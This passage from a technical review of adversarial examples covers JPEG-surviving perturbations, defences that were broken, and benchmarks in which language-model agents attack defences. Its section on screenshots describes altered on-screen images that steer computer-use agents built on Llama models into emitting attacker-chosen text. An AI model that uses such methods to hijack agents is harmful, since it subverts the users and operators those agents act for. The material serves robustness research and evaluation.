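| 100 | 0.123 | 0.269 | 0.481 |
| 90 | 0.238 | 0.215 | 0.304 |
| 75 | 0.185 | 0.171 | 0.303 |
| 60 | 0.156 | 0.304 | 0.320 |
| 50 | 0.241 | 0.194 | 0.339 |

MetaCloak-JPEG had the higher loss at all nine settings, by 0.125 on average. The paper says the largest gains came under heavy compression, but the largest gain in its results, 0.212, was at quality 100. At quality 60 the gain was only 0.016. Each result averages eight random samples with a standard deviation of about 0.1, so a gain of 0.016 could easily be chance.

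The comparison is also biased towards the new method, because that method was optimised to raise the loss used as the score, whereas PhotoGuard disturbs the encoder that prepares pictures for the generator. The experiment covered four photographs, and Fardin and colleagues call it a proof of concept. They have not yet trained DreamBooth on protected pictures, so nobody knows whether the higher loss would prevent a convincing fake.

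They also report that 91.3% of the perturbation survives JPEG. To compute this score, they multiply the cosine similarity between the perturbation before and after compression by the share of its length that remains (at most 1), then take the square root. Without the square root, the score would be 83%.

Shin and Song optimised adversarial images through differentiable JPEG in 2017, and *TAFIM* did so in 2021 to protect faces. Athalye and colleagues used the identity as JPEG's backward pass in 2018, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) uses that attack to illustrate the straight-through estimator. Fardin and colleagues are therefore mistaken in believing that theirs is the first work to make adversarial perturbations survive JPEG by sending gradients through a differentiable version of it, and that using the straight-through estimator for this is new. They cite *Differentiable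 JPEG* (Reich, Debnath and colleagues, 2024) as research on image quality, but that paper also reports strong adversarial attacks and includes a straight-through version.

The steps listed for MetaCloak-JPEG do not include colour averaging, so its backward pass through JPEG should be the identity function, as in 2018. The gradient is no longer zero, but it does not show which frequencies survive compression, although the paper suggests that it does. Information about JPEG reaches the optimiser only through the compressed pictures in the forward pass. Random blurring may also have helped move the perturbation into coarser patterns, since its gradient weakens fine ones. Fardin and colleagues plan to test how much the straight-through estimator contributes. For now, the new part is combining known methods for DreamBooth, including the gradual widening of the quality range.

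### Images inside screenshots

Some AI agents operate a computer by taking screenshots and passing them to a model that reads both images and text. In *MIP against Agent*, Aichberger, Paren and colleagues (2025) studied whether an altered image on the screen could make such a model produce an output the attacker chose. They tested open Llama 3.2 models in a Windows test environment.

The attacker controls only one region of the screen, such as a picture in a social media post, which covered about a seventh of the screen in the tests. After every PGD step, the attack sets all changes outside this region to zero, rounds the rest to whole grey levels and limits them to the allowed budget, so a screen can always display the resulting image. The agent shrinks the screenshot before passing it to the model, so the attack uses a differentiable substitute for the resizing step.

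The screen parser, a separate program that marks buttons and text with numbered boxes, has no usable gradient. Aichberger and colleagues ran it beforehand, chose a region without boxes, and checked regularly whether the altered image changed the parser's output, which it never did in their experiments.

They first optimised each image for one user request and one screenshot, then for every combination of 12 requests and 12 screenshots, drawing eight combinations at random at each step. The ranges below cover two kinds of screen and two target outputs.

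| Optimised for | Tested on | Success, most likely output | Success, random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| One combination | The same combination | 100% | 100% |
| One combination | New requests, same screen | 57–100% | 31–66% |
| One combination | Same request, new screens | 0% | 0% |
| 144 combinations | New requests and new screens | 100% | 75–90% |
| 144 combinations | The same, with a different parser | 40–98% | 24–71% |

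An image optimised for one screen could fail on new screens because the rest of the screenshot had changed, even though the pixels in the attacker's region were identical. Sampling many screens solved this, as sampling many angles did for the turtle, but took 20,000 to 28,000 steps, compared with 600 to 3,000 for a single combination.

The new screens were still similar to the old ones. The desktop icons moved but never covered the image, and the altered post always came first on the social media page. The attack succeeded less often when the agent reached the page after several steps of its own, with rates of 42% to 67% on new screens with the most likely output. The optimisation accounted for resizing but not lossy compression.

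The images did not transfer to a new model. One image optimised for three models worked on all three at least nine times in ten but failed on a fourth model from the same family. An attacker would therefore need to know which models the agents use and have access to their weights. Xu and Singh saw much better transfer between image classifiers, but their perturbations only had to cause some mistake. These images had to make the model output an exact text of 33 or 52 tokens (words or parts of words).

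### When the real transformation was not sampled

Xu and Singh studied universal perturbations, single patterns that fool a classifier on most of the pictures they are added to. They transformed the pattern before adding it to the picture, as weather might alter a sticker on a camera lens. Their score is the share of transformed patterns that still fool the classifier on at least 60% of pictures.

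An ordinary universal perturbation scored 0% on ImageNet under rotations of up to 20 degrees. A simple combination with EOT scored 69.9%, and Xu and Singh's own method scored 93.2%. Their method keeps optimising on each batch of pictures until the pattern works under enough sampled transformations. The number of samples comes from a standard bound:

n ≥ ln(2/φ) / 2ψ²

With n samples, the measured share lies within ψ of the true share with probability at least 1 − φ. Setting ψ and φ to 0.05 gives n = 738. The bound applies only to new draws from the sampled distribution, so it doesn't cover any other transformation.

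For attackers who don't know the real transformation, Xu and Singh suggest sampling random combinations of general changes to the picture's frequencies, geometry and colours. They compared this with training on fog alone.

| Trained on | Fog | Snow | JPEG | Mixed rotation, shift, shear, scaling and brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 95.2% | 69.5% | 3.9% | 0.1% |
| General changes | 78.8% | 77.8% | 73.3% | 58.3% |

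The pattern trained on fog also survived snow, which looks somewhat similar, but almost never survived JPEG. Compared with fog training, general training scored 16 points lower on fog and 69 points higher on JPEG, although JPEG was not among the transformations sampled in training. The JPEG result may not apply to uploaded photographs, because a website compresses the picture and the perturbation together. Whether a change survives then depends on how close the picture's own coefficients are to a rounding threshold.

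Fendley and colleagues found the same trade-off with patches. They optimised patches for 100 target labels on a ResNet-50, limiting the range of rotations during optimisation, and then tested the patches at every angle. Patches trained on a wider range did better on average but worse at their best angles. The researchers suggest that because one pattern has to work at many angles, parts that would work very well at one angle are replaced by parts that work moderately well at several.

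A patch's size mattered more than its angle. Patches optimised at large sizes were more likely to work when shrunk than patches optimised at small sizes were to work when enlarged, probably because a large patch relies less on individual pixels that disappear when it shrinks. Success still dropped sharply once a patch was narrower than about 30% of the picture.

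## New defences and automated attackers, 2024 to 2026

Designers still build defences from random resizing and noise, usually combined with changes inside the network, although attackers learned years ago to average over this randomness. Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan proposed one such defence, "Ensemble everything everywhere", in 2024 and reported robust accuracy of 72% on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 without adversarial training. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) reduced the released version's accuracy to 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100, changing each pixel value by at most 8/255.

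### Many resolutions and many layers

The defence turns each picture into a stack of noisy copies at different resolutions. For each copy, the program shrinks the picture to a chosen size d, adds noise, enlarges the result to the original size and adds noise again:

copy = enlarge( shrink(x, d) + noise ) + more noise

The released code also randomly changes other properties, such as contrast and colour. The network receives the whole stack at once, so it needs only one run to classify a picture.

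An ordinary network produces logits only at the end. Here several layers each have a small classifier of their own, and a rule called CrossMax combines their logits:

1. In each layer, subtract the largest logit from all the others and itself, so that the layer's favourite class scores 0.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that it has in any layer.
3. For each class, return its third-highest score across the layers.

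In this example, an attacker has fooled the last of four layers into strongly preferring "dog" for a picture of a cat.

| Layer | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| Second | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Third | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Fourth | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| Mean of the layers | 4 | 4.75 | 0.5 |
| CrossMax | 0 | −2 | −2 |

With a simple mean, the fourth layer outweighs the other three and the picture becomes a dog. CrossMax still returns "cat".

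The defence also seemed to have useful gradients. When an attacker started from a blank picture and altered it without limit to get the label "cat", recognisable cat-like features appeared, as they do with adversarially trained networks. The attack also succeeded, so the defence did not show one of the five usual signs of hidden gradients, which is that unlimited attacks fail.

### Breaking the defence step by step

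Zhang and colleagues first looked for hidden gradients in two other ways. They plotted the loss around an image and found many spikes. Holding the random choices constant made the surface much smoother, while averaging over many random choices removed the large spikes but left small ones. They then planted adversarial examples in the model to test whether the evaluation code could find them, a method Zimmermann and colleagues had proposed in 2022. The original code passed on only 60% of images, so it was too weak to support the published figures.

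To attack the defence, they first trained it with the released code. Fort and Lakshminarayanan had obtained somewhat higher figures with larger models, longer training and adversarial training, but hadn't released those models. The fair starting point is therefore the AutoAttack result in the table below. Each row from PGD onwards adds a change to the attack in the row above.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
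|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Mean instead of CrossMax | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More draws, more steps and a different loss | 11.3% | 13.8% |

Plain PGD did better than AutoAttack, probably because its many steps averaged out some of the randomness. The next change was to compute adversarial images on a copy of the model that took the mean of the layers instead of using CrossMax, then test those images on the real defence. This worked better than attacking the real defence directly. CrossMax is hard to attack with gradients because each class's score depends on only a few of the layers' logits at a time, and a small change to the image can switch which ones. A similar approach had failed against PixelDefend in 2018, but there the attacker left the purifier out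 altogether. Here the copy contains all the same layers, and an image that fools most of them will probably fool the model whichever way it combines them.

The last row uses up to 100 random draws per step and a hinge loss, which compares logits directly, in place of cross-entropy.

Schlarmann, Croce and Hein had attacked the defence independently, and the corrected paper includes their results. They used AutoAttack's version of PGD on the copy that uses the mean and averaged 100 draws per step. The attack could change each pixel by up to 24 grey levels for the first 30% of the steps, 16 for the next 30% and the permitted eight for the rest. The larger early limits help it find a promising direction. This reduced accuracy to 13.8% on CIFAR-10 and 15.9% on CIFAR-100. Combining the two groups' attacks reduced it to 10.9% and 13.6%.

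All these figures come from 100 test images, so they could be off by several points, but a drop of about 50 points on CIFAR-10 is much larger than that. The defence may still have some robustness, since ordinary networks usually fall to about 0% at this budget.

### The evaluators' own mistake

The first version of the evaluation contained a serious error. Its attack ran in several stages, and each stage measured the budget from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image. Three stages could so change a pixel by 24 grey levels instead of eight, and the final perturbations were up to ten times too large. Fort found the bug, and Zhang and colleagues corrected their results and thanked him for his comments on the new version.

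They now recommend that the attack program save its final images to disk and that a separate program check them against the original pictures and the original defence. Because the second program uses no information about the attack's stages, it would have caught this error at once.

### Asking language models to break defences

Zhang and colleagues used only known techniques, and think breaking such a defence is mainly a matter of applying them rigorously. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language-model agents could do this work. An agent is a language model that can run programs, read the results and decide what to do next. It receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to return altered versions of the images within the budget. It succeeds if the defence is less than half as accurate on the altered images as on the originals.

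To find defences, Carlini and colleagues started with 612,495 research papers from the previous ten years. A simple text classifier cut these to just over 10,000 on adversarial machine learning, and a language model cut those to 1,652 that might propose a defence. The team then checked by hand which had public code and removed near-duplicates, such as minor variants of adversarial training, which left 211. Most of the code would not run even after several hours of work, usually because it relied on outdated software or lacked instructions. The final set has 51 programs from 46 papers, including defensive distillation, thermometer encoding, TRADES, BaRT and "Ensemble everything everywhere".

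The benchmark also contains 24 teaching exercises from a Google course on evaluating robustness. They use published defences, but the course's writers made the code as simple as possible. Comparing the two sets shows how much of the difficulty comes from the research code.

| Attacker | Results from | Teaching exercises broken | Research defences broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | March 2025 | 75% | 13% |
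| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | July 2025 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | July 2025 | 87% | 37% |

The July figures come from the version that Carlini and colleagues published at the ICML conference. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did almost as well as Opus 4 on the exercises but broke less than half as many research defences, so success on simplified code is a poor guide to success on the original code.

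Even a perfect attacker would have a research score below 100%, because some of the defences work. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues keeps slightly more than half of its accuracy under AutoAttack, so AutoAttack would narrowly fail to break it by the benchmark's rule.

### Where the agents failed

Giving a model the code and asking for an attack never worked, even with eight attempts. The agents did better when Carlini and colleagues split the task into four stages. The table shows how many of the 51 research defences Claude 3.7 Sonnet took through each stage in March 2025.

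| Stage | Completed | Common reason for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Run the defence as a function from images to class probabilities | 31 | Complicated image processing outside the neural-network library |
| Make that function differentiable | 22 | A step with no obvious smooth substitute |
| Attack with one gradient step | 13 | A gradient that was not zero but pointed nowhere useful |
| Attack with many steps | 11 | Hidden gradients that the agent did not recognise |

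The agent failed on 29 defences before it had a gradient to follow, 20 of them at the first stage. With some randomised defences, it had a correct program but rejected it because two runs gave different outputs. In another case, a step had no derivative, so the agent invented a gradient using the sum of the input pixels, which is unrelated to the defence. This was an attempt at BPDA, which requires a substitute that resembles the real step.

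No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library. The agents kept calling functions that this version does not have. Such errors reflect an agent's knowledge of old software more than its understanding of adversarial examples.

The agents fell far short of expert evaluators on "Ensemble everything everywhere". The one valid attack in the March results lowered the defence's accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.7%, while Zhang and colleagues lowered it to 11%. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet cut the accuracy of a k-winners-take-all network from 85.0% to 2.0%. The training data of some models may have included a published attack on such defences. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this helped much, because success rates did not rise significantly when they gave the model the earlier attack paper.

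The project's public results page, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, lists no model newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and scores for 2026 models do not seem to be public. Agents have become much better at long programming tasks since mid-2025, so the 37% is probably well below what they could do now. In March 2025, attacks already cost only $0.51 to $3.74 per defence, depending on the model.

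### What an automated test suite can check

A test suite runs a fixed collection of attacks and diagnostics instead of inventing an attack for each defence. Talluri's AUTO-ART has more than 50 attacks and measures robustness under several kinds of budget, which can expose weaknesses that the usual l-infinity test misses. On ten CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench, accuracy under the most damaging kind of budget was on average 23.5 percentage points lower than under l-infinity. The most damaging kind was usually l1, which limits the sum of all the changes.

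Before the attacks, the program runs two quick checks. One estimates robustness without attacking at all. It compares the average distance between classes in the network's last layer of features with the average distance of images from the centre of their own class:

score = (distance between classes − distance within classes) / distance between classes

If these distances are 10 and 3, the score is 0.7. Ranking the ten models by this score gave a similar order to AutoAttack's (a rank correlation of 0.82). But all ten were on a leaderboard of robust models. The comparison included no ordinary networks, which can also separate the classes cleanly on unaltered pictures and still have no robustness.

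The other check looks for hidden gradients. Its main measure shares the name FOSC with the one used by Li and colleagues, but theirs measures how much more an attack could gain within the budget, while Talluri's is the average length of the gradient. The measure gives a warning if that length exceeds 0.1, so a vanished gradient, whose length is zero, passes. The other two measures give a warning if a black-box attack beats the white-box one, or if the gradient changes when the image receives a little noise. The program flags a model only if at least two of the three give a warning. A gradient that is zero everywhere would probably trigger only the black-box warning, so the program could miss one of the oldest forms of masking.

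In Talluri's experiments, the program caught 92% of 12 known cases. The abstract wrongly describes this figure as a share of the models the program flagged. Talluri chose the threshold to reach that rate on those same cases, and nobody has shown that it holds elsewhere. Talluri acknowledges that the tests cover only CIFAR-10, that the thresholds may need adjusting for other models, and that the gradient measure is less informative for defences with steps that have no derivative.

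A suite like this can catch known faults quickly, but it cannot replace an adaptive attack. The decisive change in the attack on "Ensemble everything everywhere" was to remove CrossMax while computing the adversarial images. A list of attacks fixed before CrossMax was invented could not have included that change.

### DRIFT and the number of draws

Some defence designers now run many of the recommended diagnostics themselves. Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, put four small filters in front of an existing ImageNet classifier and apply one at random to each picture. They train the filters to keep the classifier accurate while making the gradients through different filters as close to perpendicular as possible. An attacker who averages these gradients should get a weak and unclear signal.

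With a vision transformer as the classifier, DRIFT kept 56.74% accuracy at 4/255 under 40 steps of PGD with five random draws per step. The paper also reports 64.17% under BPDA, but that attack is weaker because it approximates the filters with the identity even though their exact gradients are available.

In an appendix, Guesmi and Shafique tested the effect of more draws. The second column below follows from the choice among four equally likely filters.

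| Draws per step | Chance that a step misses at least one filter | Accuracy at 4/255 | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | 57.62% | 37.51% |
| 10 | 22% | 44.39% | 24.81% |
| 20 | 1% | 38.57% | 18.47% |

The main results use five draws, and accuracy was still falling at 20 draws. An attacker doesn't need to sample, because running the picture through each filter once gives the exact average from four gradients. That would take less computation than the five-draw attack and would probably be stronger than the 20-draw attack.

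Perpendicular gradients also offer limited protection against a perturbation made for all four filters at once. If the filters' gradients are perpendicular and equally long, moving along their average raises the loss through each filter half as fast as moving along that filter's own gradient. The attacker needs a larger perturbation but can still raise all four losses. The paper's theorem covers only perturbations made for one filter and tested on the others.

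The training terms that separate the gradients raised accuracy on the same classifier from 8.47% to 56.74%. But these terms also make five draws a worse estimate of the average, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain is real.

Guesmi and Shafique compared the backpropagated slope with finite differences along random directions, and took the small disagreement, a median of about 0.005 to 0.008, as evidence that the gradients were informative. However, the gradient's median length was 1.67 and a picture has 150,528 values, so the slope along a random direction of length 1 is typically only 1.67/√150,528, or about 0.004. The disagreement is therefore at least as large as the typical slope being checked. A test along the gradient itself would be far more informative, because the expected slope there is 1.67 and a disagreement of 0.005 would be negligible.

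Their plot of the loss is smooth, which rules out steps and flat stretches very close to the image. But the plot covers at most 3/255 along each of two directions of length 1. Spread over all the values in the image, a move of that size changes each one by less than a hundredth of a grey level. The attack can move about 500 times as far. The plot also averages 128 draws, which removes the noise that an attacker with five draws would face.

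DRIFT kept 77.30% accuracy under Square Attack, but in that comparison the attacker knew the underlying classifier and not the filters. The figure therefore does not show how accurate DRIFT would be if Square Attack queried the complete defence. The paper reports no attack by an outside group.

### Oscillatory predictive learning

In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) report that their CIFAR-10 network reached 76.63% robust accuracy at 8/255, more than the best adversarially trained models on RobustBench. They report training it with about 1/358 of the computation used for one of those models. The network classifies 86.81% of unaltered pictures correctly.

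The network, called AKOrN, represents features as oscillators, which are arrows of length 1 that can rotate. It starts them in random directions and repeatedly turns each one according to the picture and the directions of its neighbours. This is meant to make a disturbance to a few arrows fade as their neighbours pull them back. Before the network learns any labels, Habibi and colleagues train it to predict the features of one altered view of a picture from those of another. They call the combination of this architecture and training oscillatory predictive learning (OPL).

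The main result comes from AutoAttack's version for random defences, with 20 draws per step. In a separate test using PGD with five random starts and five draws, accuracy fell from 79.80% after ten steps to 77.90% after 20, 76.51% after 50 and 76.10% after 100. The attack had nearly levelled off, so more steps would probably reduce accuracy only slightly. This rules out too few steps as the main problem, but an attack can also level off because it follows poor gradients.

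Square Attack left accuracy at 81.81%. Habibi and colleagues point out that a black-box attack should do worse than a white-box one if the gradients are informative. But random starting directions also disturb the scores that Square Attack relies on, so its poor performance is weaker evidence that the gradients are informative than it would be for a network without randomness.

Another black-box test gave the opposite result. Habibi and colleagues computed adversarial images on an ordinary ResNet-50 and submitted them unchanged.

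| Test on CIFAR-10 | AKOrN alone | OPL |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered pictures | 84.99% | 86.81% |
| AutoAttack for random defences | 64.98% | 76.63% |
| Images computed on a ResNet-50 | 67.05% | 70.59% |

Transferred images, made without any knowledge of the network, lowered OPL's accuracy more than the white-box attack did. This is the second of the five signs of hidden gradients. It also happened with an l2 budget of 0.5, where accuracy was 78.52% on the transferred images and 82.11% under white-box PGD. OPL's robust accuracy in the usual l-infinity test is therefore at most 70.59%, and Habibi and colleagues accept that stronger attacks may lower it further.

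AKOrN alone did not show this sign. The extra training seems to add almost 12 points under AutoAttack but only 3.5 against transferred images, so part of its benefit may come from making the gradient less useful to an attacker.

When the oscillators were arrows in four dimensions instead of two, accuracy on unaltered pictures rose to 92.06% but robust accuracy fell to 0.03%, so the attack program can break a closely related network. The two-dimensional version may be more robust, or its gradients may be harder to follow, and the comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations. The five main runs agreed closely, but two runs listed with identical settings in an appendix had robust accuracies of 75.85% and 30.13%, and the paper does not explain the gap.

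Randomness is probably not the main source of the measured robustness. A version with fixed starting directions scored 76.81%, about the same as the random one. An evaluator could attack that version without EOT, run the standard AutoAttack on it, and check its gradients with finite differences. Habibi and colleagues did not do this. Their paper, like the one on DRIFT, contains only the designers' own attacks.
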